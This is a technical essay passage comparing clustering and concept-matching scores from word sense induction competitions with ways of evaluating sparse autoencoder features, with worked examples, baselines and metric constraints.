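The I2R system came fifth in the best-match ranking, which included the single-group baseline, and first under the learned mapping. It labelled 81.6% of test uses correctly, against 78.7% for always choosing the most frequent sense. That gain is real, but much of the score comes from the labelled examples used to learn the mapping. Agirre and Soroa sorted uses into two groups at random and still scored 78.6%, because both groups mapped to the most frequent sense. With 1,000 random groups the score fell to 31.8%, because many groups had no labelled examples from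 which to learn a mapping.

Manandhar and Klapaftis objected that mapping several groups to one sense hides the fact that the program split that sense, and that the mapping is unreliable for a program with many small groups. They also objected that the result depended heavily on how the organisers had divided the data. UOY, the system with the most groups, scored 77.7% on the official split and 81.3% on a random one, which moved it from below the most-frequent-sense baseline to second place. They recommended repeating the evaluation over several splits, and the 2013 competition used five.

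For features, the usual learned mapping is a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from one or more activations. SPARC shortlists 20 features for each concept, trains a probe on each one separately, picks the best on validation data and reports its performance on separate test data.

Which method detects concepts better can depend on how many features the probe may use. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests two ways of combining several SAEs. Naive bagging trains them independently and pools their features, while boosting trains each new SAE on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct. Naive bagging detected concepts better when the probe could use only one feature, but boosting was better as soon as the probe could use two. The paper suggests that boosting finds more specific features, which have to be combined to detect a general concept.

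Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, lets the data determine the number of features. His method labels each patch of a generated image according to whether it shows the concept, then ranks features by how much larger their share of the total activation is on that concept than on others. It searches for the smallest set, of up to 64 features, whose probe reaches 95% of the accuracy of a probe that uses every feature. It tests both probes on images held back from training. The size of the set is also informative, since a concept that needs 40 features is more scattered than one that needs two. However, accuracy is a weak target for small objects, just as raw agreement is for rare concepts. If the concept covers 5% of patches, a probe that always predicts "no" is 95% accurate, so it would pass with a single useless feature.

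A probe can also use a feature as evidence against the concept, or combine many features that are each only weak evidence. High accuracy therefore shows that the concept can be recovered from the features, but not that any one feature or simple group of features matches it.

### Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit

Klotz and colleagues designed a procedure between these extremes, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, which lets several features represent a concept together but doesn't weight them. For each concept, it works as follows.

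1. Start with all the instances that have the concept's label, and choose the feature that agrees with them best.
2. Remove from the target every instance on which that feature is active.
3. Choose the feature that agrees best with the remaining instances, and add it to the group. The group counts as active on an instance if any of its features is active there.
4. Check the F1 of the whole group against the original labels. If the new feature has not raised it, drop the feature and stop. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

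The search also stops when the group reaches a maximum size, three by default. MATCHScore is the average final F1 over all concepts.

If a concept has 100 instances, divided equally among four features that never fire on anything else, each feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so one-to-one matching gives an F1 of 0.40. As the procedure adds the second, third and fourth features, the F1 rises to 0.67, 0.86 and 1.00. With the default limit of three features, it would stop at 0.86.

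The procedure works because it removes the covered instances. Taking the features with the highest individual F1 tends to collect near-duplicates and features that add mostly false positives. Klotz and colleagues compared the two approaches on COCO with groups of up to ten features. With an SAE of 256 features, taking the individual best scored 0.08 and matching pursuit scored 0.34. With 2,048 features, the scores were 0.16 and 0.40.

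The meaning of "agrees best" in steps 1 and 3 matters too. The candidates are versions of the F score,

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

where P is precision and R is recall. F1 is the version with β = 1, and a smaller β gives precision more influence. Suppose the SAE in the example has a fifth, broader feature that is active on 80 of the 100 instances and on 100 unrelated images. Its F1 is 0.57, so a procedure that selects by F1 takes it first. The group can only grow, so those 100 false positives are permanent. If the 80 instances are spread evenly over the four pure features, the best result with three features is 0.62. With β = 0.5, the broad feature scores 0.49 and each pure feature scores 0.63, so the procedure picks pure features and reaches 0.86. Klotz and colleagues saw the same pattern in real data, where selecting by F1 started faster but stalled sooner, and they recommend β = 0.5.

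Their motivating example doesn't quite fit the algorithm. They suggest that "striped belly" might be split into a feature for stripes and a feature for bellies. This concept needs both features to be active at once. The algorithm uses "or", although their formula for MATCHScore prints the symbol for "and", so the group would fire on every striped wing and every plain belly. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examines the "and" rule and finds that it lowers recall when features cover different portions of a concept. In the example with four pure features, requiring any two to be active together would give an F1 of zero. Neither rule suits every concept, and a procedure that allowed both would have far more combinations to search.

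*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies agents playing a game with hidden rules, also combines features with "or", but without a search. It takes every feature whose precision for a concept exceeds a threshold and measures how often at least one of them fires when the concept is present. Repeating this at different thresholds gives a curve instead of a single score. The method handles rarely firing features poorly, because a feature that fires only once, on an instance that happens to have the label, has perfect precision.

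### What the matching study found

Klotz and colleagues tested their procedure on four types of SAE. TopK keeps the 32 largest activations for each image, and BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch, averaging 32 per image. JumpReLU learns a separate cutoff for each feature, and Matryoshka learns smaller sets of features nested within larger ones. Klotz and colleagues trained each type with 128, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 features, on image representations from two models (CLIP and DINOv2) and on two datasets (CUB and COCO), for a total of 96 combinations.

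Matching pursuit scored higher than one-to-one matching for every type of SAE. When it selects by F1, its raw score on the same data can't be lower, because it starts with the feature that one-to-one matching would pick and adds others only if they raise the F1. It still scored higher after Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained SAE matched in the same way. This result is more informative because the untrained SAE's score had also benefited from the freedom to add features.

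All the SAEs scored well below classifiers trained directly on CLIP's or DINOv2's representations, so the models contained information about the attributes that no small group of features captured. Larger groups might have captured some of it. When Klotz and colleagues raised the limit to 20 features for one SAE on CUB, about half the attributes used more than five. They suggest that an SAE hasn't really learned an attribute if it requires more than ten features, which seems reasonable if people are supposed to inspect the features.

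They also tested whether making activations binary had discarded useful information, by running a similar search on the raw activation strengths. On COCO, the raw-strength search was competitive for small and medium SAEs. On CUB it scored close to zero, and with one feature per attribute it did worse than on an untrained SAE. They attribute this partly to the labels, which are also binary. The comparison supports using binary features with binary labels. It can't show whether a feature for yellow fires more strongly on yellower birds, because the labels don't record how yellow a bird is.

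### Accidental matches

An untrained SAE has random weights, so it hasn't learned any concepts. But in Klotz and colleagues' tests, its matching score was above zero and rose steadily as the number of features increased from 128 to 4,096, on both datasets and both models.

To see why, suppose a concept is present in 5 of 1,000 photographs, and every feature fires on 10 photographs chosen at random. About one feature in 20 will fire on at least one of the five, and about one in 1,100 on at least two. The table gives the most likely value of the best F1.

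| Number of random features | Best single feature | Best group of up to three |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 4,096 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

With 128 features, the best one usually hits a single photograph. With 4,096, there are nearly always some that hit two, so the score doubles even though no feature has anything to do with the concept. Allowing groups of features raises the score again, because the procedure can search all the features for one that happens to hit the photographs its first choice missed. Searching over thresholds has a similar effect. Simon and Zou had 10,240 features per layer, 433 concepts and five thresholds, or about 22 million combinations per layer.

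Subtracting the untrained SAE's score removes the average effect of this luck, so an SAE doesn't rank higher just because it is larger. The correction is rough because a trained SAE that matched every concept perfectly would have no accidental matches to remove, but the full untrained score would still be subtracted. The untrained score can also reflect more than luck, since the untrained SAE receives real image representations from CLIP or DINOv2, and random combinations of these can be slightly informative.

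To check that MATCHScore measures something learned, Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. MATCHScore was clearly lower in both cases, for single features as well as groups, and so were the scores on their separate test with edited images. Several established scores were worse at telling trained SAEs from these controls. One, which measures whether the images that activate a feature resemble each other, hardly changed. Another, which measures whether the SAE preserves the neighbours of each image, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

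Passing this check is necessary, but a completely untrained SAE is a weak baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built stronger baselines by fixing either the feature directions or the activation patterns at random values. These partly random SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on probing with a few features (0.69 against 0.72), and did about as well on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). Klotz and colleagues did not test MATCHScore on such SAEs.

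Randomising the model instead of the SAE tests whether the features reflect what the model learned or only patterns in its input. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that scores based on written explanations could be similar for SAEs from trained and randomised language models. By contrast, most measures based on human labels in *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, gave clearly better scores to SAEs from the trained model. When Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of their protein model, no SAE features matched the Swiss-Prot concepts, though hundreds still matched individual types of amino acid. A feature can recognise an amino acid from the input alone, so a list of such simple concepts would have made the shuffled model look interpretable.

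The most direct protection against accidental matches is to choose features on one set of labels and score them on another. In the calculation above, the lucky feature with an F1 of 0.27 would be expected to score below 0.01 on a thousand new photographs. Simon and Zou chose features using 25,000 proteins and reported F1 on another 25,000. Klotz and colleagues don't describe such a split for MATCHScore. Adding one would take little work and would remove lucky matches for each individual concept, which subtracting an average can't do.

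## What each clustering score rewards

An F1 score measures how well one feature, or a small set of features, matches one concept. Linguists usually wanted to score a whole grouping, including the groups left unmatched. Several such scores are in use, and the choice of score can change which program ranks first. When Mosolova and colleagues tested recent WSI programs on data from the 2010 competition, a different program came first on each of the four scores they reported.

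### Four scores for one grouping

In their report on that competition, Manandhar and Klapaftis imagine a word with 181 uses and three senses. A program has sorted the uses into four groups.

| | Sense 1 | Sense 2 | Sense 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| Group 2 | 20 | 50 | 0 | 70 |
| Group 3 | 1 | 10 | 60 | 71 |
| Group 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 36 | 70 | 75 | 181 |

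Groups 2 and 3 each consist mainly of one sense. Group 1 is a mixture, and Group 4 is pure but contains only five of the 36 uses of Sense 1.

Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, proposed a score based on entropy. With S for the senses, K for the groups and H for entropy as before, homogeneity (h), completeness (c) and V-measure (V) are

h = 1 − H(S | K) / H(S)

c = 1 − H(K | S) / H(K)

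V = 2hc / (h + c)

In the example, the uncertainty about the sense is 1.520 bits, and knowing the group reduces it to 0.906, so h is 0.404. The uncertainty about the group is 1.661 bits, and knowing the sense reduces it to 1.046, so c is 0.370. Their harmonic mean is 0.386. The reduction is the same in both directions, because it is the mutual information I(S; K), so the formula can also be written as

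V = 2 I(S; K) / (H(S) + H(K))

V-measure uses every cell of the table, so it separates the two imaginary programs that tied at 0.714 under best-match F1. Their V-measures are 0.275 and 0.455.

Paired F-score looks at pairs of uses. Let p_K be the number of pairs that share a group, p_S the number that share a sense, and p_KS the number that share both. Precision is p_KS / p_K and recall is p_KS / p_S, so their harmonic mean is

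F = 2 p_KS / (p_K + p_S)

A group of n uses contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The four groups therefore contain 595 + 2,415 + 2,485 + 10 = 5,505 pairs. The three senses contain 5,820 pairs, and 3,435 pairs share both a group and a sense. Precision is therefore 3,435/5,505 = 0.624, recall is 3,435/5,820 = 0.590, and the paired F-score is 0.607.

B-cubed starts from single uses. The precision of a use is the proportion of its group that has the same sense, counting the use itself. Its recall is the proportion of its sense that is in the same group. A use of Sense 3 in Group 1 has a precision of 15/35, or 0.43, and a recall of 15/75, or 0.20. If nᵢⱼ is the number of uses in group i with sense j, the averages over all N uses are

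P = (1/N) Σ nᵢⱼ² / (size of group i)

R = (1/N) Σ nᵢⱼ² / (size of sense j)

In the example P is 0.612 and R is 0.576, and their harmonic mean is 0.593.

The adjusted Rand index goes back to pairs. It is one of the most common criteria for evaluating clustering, according to *A close-up comparison of the misclassification error distance*. The unadjusted version is the proportion of all pairs that the program and the annotators treat alike, whether both put the pair together or both keep it apart. In the example it is 0.727. But 8,400 of the 11,835 agreements are pairs that both keep apart, and even a poor grouping gets many of those right by accident. The adjusted version subtracts the agreement to expect by chance:

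ARI = (p_KS − E) / (½(p_K + p_S) − E), with E = p_K p_S / T

T is the total number of pairs, here 16,290. E is the average number of pairs that would share both a group and a sense if we shuffled the uses at random while keeping the group sizes fixed. Here E is 1,967, so the index is 0.397.

### Two useless answers

These scores don't share a scale, so a paired F-score of 0.607 can't be compared directly with a V-measure of 0.386. Each score is easier to interpret alongside the results for two baselines that contain no information about meaning. The one-cluster baseline puts all 181 uses in a single group, and the singleton baseline puts each use in its own group.

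| | Program's four groups | One cluster | Singletons |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-measure | 0.386 | 0 | 0.337 |
| Paired F-score | 0.607 | 0.526 | 0 |
| B-cubed F | 0.593 | 0.530 | 0.033 |
| Adjusted Rand index | 0.397 | 0 | 0 |

With one cluster, knowing a use's cluster gives no information about its sense, so homogeneity and V-measure are both 0, even though completeness is perfect. The two F-scores are much higher because recall is 1 for both, and precision is roughly the chance that two randomly chosen uses share a sense, about 0.36 here. That chance rises when one sense is dominant. For a word with two senses split 90 to 10, the one-cluster baseline would get about 0.90 on both F-scores.

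Putting each use in its own group reverses the pattern. No two uses share a group, so recall is 0 under paired F-score. Precision is undefined, but the combined formula gives a score of 0. B-cubed counts each use as its own neighbour, so a use's recall is 1 divided by the number of uses in its sense. These values add up to 1 for each sense, so average recall is the number of senses divided by the number of uses, or 3/181.

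The singletons baseline gets a V-measure 87% as high as the program's. Its homogeneity is perfect, because a group with one use can't mix senses. Its completeness is 0.203, even though it separates every pair of uses that belongs together. Manandhar and Klapaftis explain that V-measure has a different worst case. Completeness reaches 0 only when every sense is spread over all the groups in proportion to their sizes, so that knowing a use's sense doesn't help to predict its group. With singletons, knowing that a use has Sense 1 narrows its possible groups from 181 to 36, so completeness is above 0.

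V-measure also penalizes further splitting only weakly. Singletons have the highest possible mutual information, H(S), and only H(K), the logarithm of the number of uses, lowers their score. If the word had 10,000 uses in the same proportions, singletons would still have a V-measure of 0.21, but a B-cubed score below 0.001. In the 2007 competition data, where about 18% of the senses occurred only once in the test set, singletons had an average V-measure of 21.6%, and the best program had 16.5%. Manandhar and Klapaftis still chose V-measure for 2010 because it evaluates every group. They then added paired F-score because V-measure tended to favour programs that produced many groups.

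The adjusted Rand index gives 0 to both baselines. With one cluster, p_KS and E are both 5,820, and with singletons they are both 0, so the numerator is 0 in either case. This shared baseline score makes the index the easiest of the four scores to interpret, but counting pairs gives it other weaknesses.

### Four constraints on a good score

*A comparison of Extrinsic Clustering Evaluation Metrics based on Formal Constraints* (Amigó, Gonzalo and colleagues, 2009) tests clustering scores on four kinds of paired groupings. In each pair, one grouping seems clearly better than the other, and the test is whether a score rates it higher.

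- **Homogeneity:** dividing a group that mixes two senses into two pure groups should raise the score.
- **Completeness:** merging two groups that contain only the same sense should raise the score.
- **Rag bag:** adding an item that belongs nowhere should do less harm to a group that is already a jumble than to a pure one.
- **Size versus quantity:** removing one item from a large group should do less harm than breaking up many small groups.

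Eight volunteers compared pairs of groupings made from the titles of Spanish news stories, to test whether people share these preferences. Out of 40 judgments for each constraint, volunteers agreed with homogeneity in 37, completeness in 36, rag bag in 38, and size versus quantity in all 40. The panel was small and the examples were built to be clear. The result supports the constraints as common sense about sorting news stories, but people with a different purpose might not need all four.

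The table shows which scores meet them. Amigó and colleagues did not analyze the adjusted Rand index, but its entries follow from its formula.

| | Homogeneity | Completeness | Rag bag | Size versus quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-match F1 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Paired F-score | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Adjusted Rand index | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| V-measure | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| B-cubed F | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

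Best-match F1 fails the first two constraints because a program can merge or divide unmatched groups without changing the score. The name "normalised mutual information" can also mislead, because it covers scores with different denominators. V-measure is one form, but Mosolova and colleagues tested another, which did not change when they merged two pure groups of the same sense.

For the rag bag constraint, suppose one group contains four uses of a single sense and another contains one use each of four other senses. A ninth use, with a sense of its own, must be added to one of them. B-cubed F is 0.66 if it joins the pure group and 0.71 if it joins the mixed group, because the precision of the four uses already there falls from 1 to 4/5 in the pure group but only from 1/4 to 1/5 in the mixed one. Scores based on counting pairs don't reflect this difference, since the ninth use forms four wrong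 pairs in either group. Paired F-score is 0.55 in both cases, and the adjusted Rand index is 0.40.

V-measure also stays the same, at 0.61. For a group of n uses, the contribution to H(S | K) is proportional to n log n minus the sum of m log m over the senses in the group, where m is the number of uses of each sense. Adding a use with a sense of its own changes n to n + 1 and adds 1 log 1, which is 0, to the sum. The increase in H(S | K) therefore depends only on the size of the group, not on whether the group was pure.

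The last constraint is about how much weight a score gives to large groups. Suppose a word has one sense with five uses and four senses with two uses each. One program separates a single use from the group of five. Another splits each of the four small senses in two. Each program breaks four pairs of uses that belong together, so both get a paired F-score of 0.83 and an adjusted Rand index of 0.80. B-cubed F is 0.93 for the first program and 0.82 for the second, because the second error halves the recall of eight uses.

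Pair counts give large groups extra weight because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size. In the 181-use example, Sense 1 has 20% of the uses but only 11% of the pairs that share a sense. *Revisiting Lexicon Evaluation in Unsupervised Word Discovery* (Malan, Slabbert and Kamper, 2026) reports the same problem in the standard score for programs that discover words in recorded speech. That score averages differences in pronunciation over all pairs that share a group, so a group of ten contributes 45 comparisons and a group of four only six. The paper reweights the comparisons so that each group counts in proportion to its size. None of its new scores meets the rag bag constraint, which is perhaps the easiest of the four to do without.

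B-cubed has the best record here, meeting all four constraints, but the constraints only cover which of two similar groupings should score higher, not how a grouping should compare with a trivial one. In the earlier example, B-cubed gives the one-cluster baseline 0.530, close to the program's 0.593. An evaluator who chose B-cubed because it meets the constraints would still have to report that baseline next to every result.

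### When groups overlap

Features overlap, which makes some scores easy to cheat. Amigó and colleagues studied this problem using a competition in which programs grouped web pages by which person of a given name they mentioned. A page could mention two people called John Smith and so belong to two groups. The competition's official scores were purity, based on the most common label in each group, and inverse purity, based on the group that best covers each label.

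A participant had suggested a cheat that puts all the pages in one big group and also puts a copy of each page in its own group. The big group gives perfect inverse purity, and the single-page groups raise purity. This answer would have come second on the two scores combined, even though it assigns each page both to a John Smith who appears on every page and to a different one who appears only on that page.

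Amigó and colleagues extended B-cubed to overlapping groups by counting how many groups and how many labels two items share. The pair's precision and recall follow from these counts as in fuzzy B-cubed, so precision falls when the items share more groups than labels. The copies that the cheat creates therefore drop it to the bottom of the precision ranking.

The same rule would be too harsh on an SAE. Two sentences about birds might share 20 active features because they have similar grammar, length and tone, but share only the label "bird". Precision for that pair would be 1/20, even if all 20 features were excellent. The web pages had a complete set of labels for the people they mentioned, so an extra shared group was a mistake. No concept list is complete enough to count an extra shared feature as a mistake, so it makes more sense to score features one concept at a time.

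### Clustering scores for a single feature

Clustering scores can give badly wrong results when applied directly to the two-by-two table for one feature and one concept. The tokens on which the feature is active would form one group and the remaining tokens the other, with "concept present" and "concept absent" as the two labels.

Suppose a concept is present in 100 of 10,000 tokens, and a feature is active on 50 of those and 50 others. Its precision and recall are both 50%. The table compares this feature with one that never fires.

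| | Half-right feature | Feature that never fires |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| V-measure | 0.32 | 0 |
| Adjusted Rand index | 0.49 | 0 |
| Paired F-score | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| B-cubed F | 0.985 | 0.990 |

B-cubed, the score that meets all of Amigó and colleagues' constraints, ranks the feature that never fires above the half-right feature. The feature that never fires gets the same score as the one-cluster baseline, which is very high because 99% of the tokens share one "sense", the absence of the concept. The half-right feature loses a little by moving 50 irrelevant tokens out of that group. Paired F-score also ranks the feature that never fires first, by about 0.0001.

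V-measure and the adjusted Rand index avoid this mistake, but they compare only how the tokens are divided and ignore which side is active. A feature that fires on all 9,900 tokens without the concept, and on none with it, would score a perfect 1 on both measures and have an F1 of 0. The feature contains complete information about the concept, but anyone who read its active examples would describe it as the opposite of the concept.

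F1 fits the two-by-two table better because it leaves out the tokens where the feature is inactive and the concept is absent. The ideas behind the clustering scores are more useful for measuring how widely a concept is spread across features.

### The effective number of features

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, measure this spread with an entropy. For each concept c, they average every feature's activation over the inputs labelled with c, then divide each average by the total. If pₖ is the resulting share of feature k, the effective number of features is

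EffFeat(c) = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the concept's distribution over features. Completeness uses the same kind of entropy. To get H(K | S), we calculate the entropy for each sense, using numbers of uses instead of activations, and then average over the senses, weighted by size. Completeness divides H(K | S) by H(K) and subtracts the result from 1. EffFeat instead takes the exponential of its entropy, which turns it into a count, so a concept spread evenly over five features has an EffFeat of exactly 5.

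The effective number of groups is lower when a sense's uses are spread unevenly. In the 181-use example, Sense 1 appears in all four groups, but its effective number is 2.9 because 20 of its 36 uses are in Group 2. The effective number is 2.2 for Sense 2 and 1.6 for Sense 3.

Yang and colleagues applied the measure to a GPT-2 model that they had trained further on biographies of 1,000 invented people. The concepts were six kinds of fact that could be asked about a person, such as birth city or employer. In an ordinary SAE, the effective number of features ranged from hundreds to thousands per concept at every layer, and the share of the most active feature was close to zero. They then continued training the SAE with labels, reserving one feature for each concept. In the resulting AlignSAE, the effective number was about 1 from the middle layers onward.

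The ordinary SAE clearly had no single dominant feature for "birth city". But the size of its EffFeat score is weaker evidence of splitting than it seems, because EffFeat counts every feature that is active on questions about birth cities, including any that respond to question marks, people's names or questions in general. Those features would be equally active for the other five concepts, so they are not fragments of "birth city". A long tail of weak features also raises EffFeat a lot. If one feature had half the total activation and another 1,000 shared the rest equally, EffFeat would be 63.

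The comparison with AlignSAE is uneven too. In Yang and colleagues' definition of the measure, the sum runs over the six reserved features, so AlignSAE could not have scored above 6. The ordinary SAE could have scored in the hundreds only if its sum covered many more features. The fall from hundreds to 1 therefore reflects both the training and a change in which features are counted.

Like completeness, EffFeat doesn't penalize lumping. An SAE with a single feature that was always active would have an EffFeat of 1 for every concept, just as the one-cluster baseline has perfect completeness. Yang and colleagues guard against this by separately checking whether the most active reserved feature is the right one. At layer 0 it was right for 24% of test questions, compared with 17% by chance, and at layer 6 it was right for all of them.

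They also report the mutual information gap, which compares how much information the best and second-best features carry about a concept. For the ordinary SAE, it was 0.000 on all six concepts. This fits their account of scattered concepts, but two duplicate features that each tracked a concept perfectly would also give a gap of zero.

Klotz and colleagues' matching procedure suggests much less scattering, since about half the bird attributes in their test needed no more than five features. Their models and data were different, but so was their counting rule, which adds a feature only if it improves the match with the concept. A feature that responds to every photograph therefore doesn't count. This makes their number more relevant to someone who wants to know how many features to inspect.

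### Adding and removing labels

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests scores for individual units of neural networks by changing the labels, whereas Amigó and colleagues tested clustering scores by changing the groups. The paper collects 18 scores, most of which researchers had already used to judge whether a written description fits a unit. It shows that all 18 can be calculated from two lists: how active the unit is on each input, and whether the described concept is present in that input.

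They explain the problem with six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit for pets is active on the dogs and the cat. If we only check whether its active pictures fit the description, "animal" does as well as "pet", because all three are animals. If we only check whether the unit is active whenever the concept is present, "dog" does as well as "pet". The F1 score is 1 for "pet", 0.80 for "dog" and 0.67 for "animal".

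Oikarinen and colleagues generalise this with two tests. The missing labels test starts with the best label for a unit and removes it from a random half of the inputs that have it, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra labels test adds the label to random inputs until about twice as many have it, which makes the concept too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. To pass, a score on a scale from 0 to 1 has to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units. They ran the tests on ideal simulated units and on real ones from image and language models. The real units included ordinary neurons and probes, but no SAE features.

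The five scores that passed were F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union, which divides the number of inputs with both the activity and the concept by the number with either. Intersection over union always ranks descriptions in the same order as F1. The table gives the percentage of real units for which some of the scores fell.

| | Missing labels | Extra labels |
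|---|---|---|
| Precision of the unit | 98.7% | 0% |
| Recall of the unit | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Correlation, top and random inputs only | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |

(Oikarinen and colleagues use the names "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity. The table treats the unit as a detector of the concept.)

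Adding labels can't lower precision, since an extra label can only turn a false alarm into a correct detection. One of the most common ways to check a description is to show people the inputs that most activate a unit and ask whether the description fits. That procedure measures only precision, so it can't show whether "animal" is too broad for the pets unit.

Accuracy fails because on most inputs the unit is inactive and the concept is absent. Suppose an ideal unit is active on ten of 10,000 inputs, and only those ten have the label. Removing five labels lowers accuracy by 0.0005, which is less than the required drop of 0.001, while F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. For units that were active on more than 10% of inputs, every score except precision passed the simulated extra labels test. SAE features are usually active much less often. For a feature that fires on one input in 100,000, like the median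 feature in Shin and Kim's SAE, removing half the labels would lower accuracy by 0.000005.

A good score can have the same weakness if it is calculated on a specially chosen sample. Correlation passes both tests when it is calculated on all inputs. To save effort, some researchers calculate it on a sample in which half the inputs activate the unit strongly and half are random. Bricken and colleagues used a rank-based version for their features. Oikarinen and colleagues imitated this with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones, and correlation then failed. If a concept is present in 0.2% of inputs and we double its labels, the chance that any of the 25 random inputs gets a new label is only about 5%, so the sample will usually look the same whether the description is right or twice as broad as it should be.

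Generated data causes the opposite problem. Some evaluators ask an image model for pictures of "striped wings" and compare a unit's activity on those with its activity on an ordinary collection. Some pictures in the ordinary collection also show striped wings, but nobody has labelled them. Evaluators therefore tend to use scores that missing labels hardly affect, but these scores fail the missing labels test and favour descriptions that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated data to measure how often the unit responds to the concept and real data to measure how often its activity fits the description, then combining the two.

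The two tests closely match Amigó and colleagues' first two constraints. Removing labels leaves the unit active on inputs outside the concept, violating homogeneity. Adding labels leaves part of the concept outside the unit's activity, violating completeness. The other two constraints have no counterpart because they compare errors in several groups, while these tests apply to one unit at a time. The label tests also cover rarity, which the constraints leave out. For example, on the two-by-two table for the ideal unit with ten active inputs, removing half the labels lowers B-cubed by only 0.00075, so B-cubed would fail the label-removal test.

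Passing is easy, as Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge, because a score only has to fall slightly. They therefore ran a second test on units whose meaning they already knew, such as the output neuron for a particular class of image. A good score should rank the correct description of each unit above the incorrect ones. On their scale, 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Correlation did best at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, the area under the precision-recall curve at 0.84, and F1 at 0.81. Precision alone reached 0.67 and correlation on the special sample 0.66. Recall alone reached 0.80, almost as much as F1, although it had failed the missing labels test.

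Oikarinen and colleagues think F1 did worse than correlation because it needs a threshold for counting a unit as active. A threshold discards information, and one that suits some units will be wrong for others. This may matter less for SAE features, which are exactly zero on most inputs, so zero is a natural threshold. Klotz and colleagues gained nothing from using raw activation strengths, but they were searching for groups of features to fit a concept, while Oikarinen and colleagues were choosing a description for a single unit. Neither study compares F1 with correlation on individual SAE features, so an evaluator who has both the activation strengths and the labels should probably report both scores.

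## Trivial baselines and agreement by chance

An F1 score or a correlation is hard to interpret until we know what a useless method would score on the same data. In WSI, this comparison has repeatedly shown that apparent progress was not real. Interpretability researchers have begun to make the same comparison for features, and some of their results are just as discouraging.

### The 2010 competition

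In the SemEval-2010 competition, which Manandhar and Klapaftis helped to organise, 26 systems sorted 8,915 uses of 50 nouns and 50 verbs. The organisers scored them with V-measure, paired F-score and a learned mapping like the one from 2007, this time averaged over five random splits of the data.

Four of the 26 systems deliberately put each use in a random group. Ted Pedersen, a computational linguist at the University of Minnesota Duluth, had entered them. After the competition, he tried larger numbers of random groups and reported the results in *Duluth-WSI* (Pedersen, 2010). The table compares some of the random groupings with three serious entries. All scores are percentages.

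| | Groups per word | V-measure | Paired F-score | Learned mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermit | 10.8 | 16.2 | 26.7 | 58.3 |
| UoY | 11.5 | 15.7 | 49.8 | 62.4 |
| Duluth-WSI-SVD-Gap | 1.02 | 0.0 | 63.3 | 58.7 |
| One group for all uses | 1 | 0 | 63.5 | 58.7 |
| Random groups | 2 | 2.3 | 47.8 | 58.5 |
| Random groups | 10 | 8.6 | 16.1 | 54.8 |
| Random groups | 50 | 23.2 | 2.3 | 34.2 |
| A group for each use | about 89 | 31.7 | 0 | – |

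Hermit had the highest V-measure of any entry, but it came second to last on paired F-score, slightly behind a program that sorted uses into five groups at random. No system beat the paired F-score of 63.5 that comes from putting all of a word's uses in one group. The closest system scored 63.3, and it also put all the uses in one group for nearly every word.

Pedersen argued that a score should at least be low for random answers, but V-measure rose steadily as he increased the number of random groups. His program that sorted uses into ten groups at random came sixth in the competition, and with either 33 or 50 groups it would have won. Giving each use its own group would have scored almost twice as much as the winner, Hermit.

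Random groups score above zero because the samples are small. If we deal 89 uses into 50 groups, most groups get only one or two uses, and many of these are pure by luck. With fewer groups, the average mutual information between a random grouping and the senses is roughly

I ≈ (g − 1)(s − 1) / 2n

for g groups, s senses and n uses, using natural logarithms. Take a word with 90 uses and four senses that account for 70%, 15%, 10% and 5% of them. Ten random groups would share about 27/180 = 0.15 units of information with the senses, for a V-measure of about 0.09. This is close to the average of 8.6% that Pedersen measured. With 900 uses, it would be only about 0.01. The adjusted Rand index avoids the problem, because random groupings average zero on it at any sample size.

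Paired F-score ranked the random programs at the bottom but the one-cluster baseline at the top. Pedersen called this frustrating but reasonable, since one sense of a word often dominates. A good system can still beat the baseline under this measure, and a perfect one would score 100%.

A fairer test of Hermit is to compare its groups with about as many random groups. Hermit scored 16.2 and 26.7 on the first two measures, against 8.6 and 16.1 for ten random groups, so it had learned something about meaning. On paired F-score, however, its groups matched the senses no better than no division at all. The evidence for UoY is stronger, because it beat ten random groups by a wide margin on all three measures and had the best result under the learned mapping. The organisers concluded that the field lacked unbiased ways to evaluate clustering.

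### Random answers and the learned mapping

People had already argued about the learned mapping three years earlier, on the mailing list for the 2007 competition. In *random baselines on supervised evaluation* (Pedersen, 2007), Pedersen questioned what the measure was measuring, because two random groups did as well under the mapping as always choosing the most frequent sense, at about 79%. When he treated the same kind of random labels directly as sense labels, without a mapping, they scored only about 28%.

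The organisers replied that they had expected this result. They still thought the measure useful, since some systems had beaten the most frequent sense baseline under the mapping but not on the unsupervised F-score. A week later they reported a bug in their script. When a test use belonged to a group with no labelled examples, the script chose the first sense instead of giving no answer. This had made random answers with hundreds of groups score far too high and had slightly changed some competitors' scores, though not their ranking.

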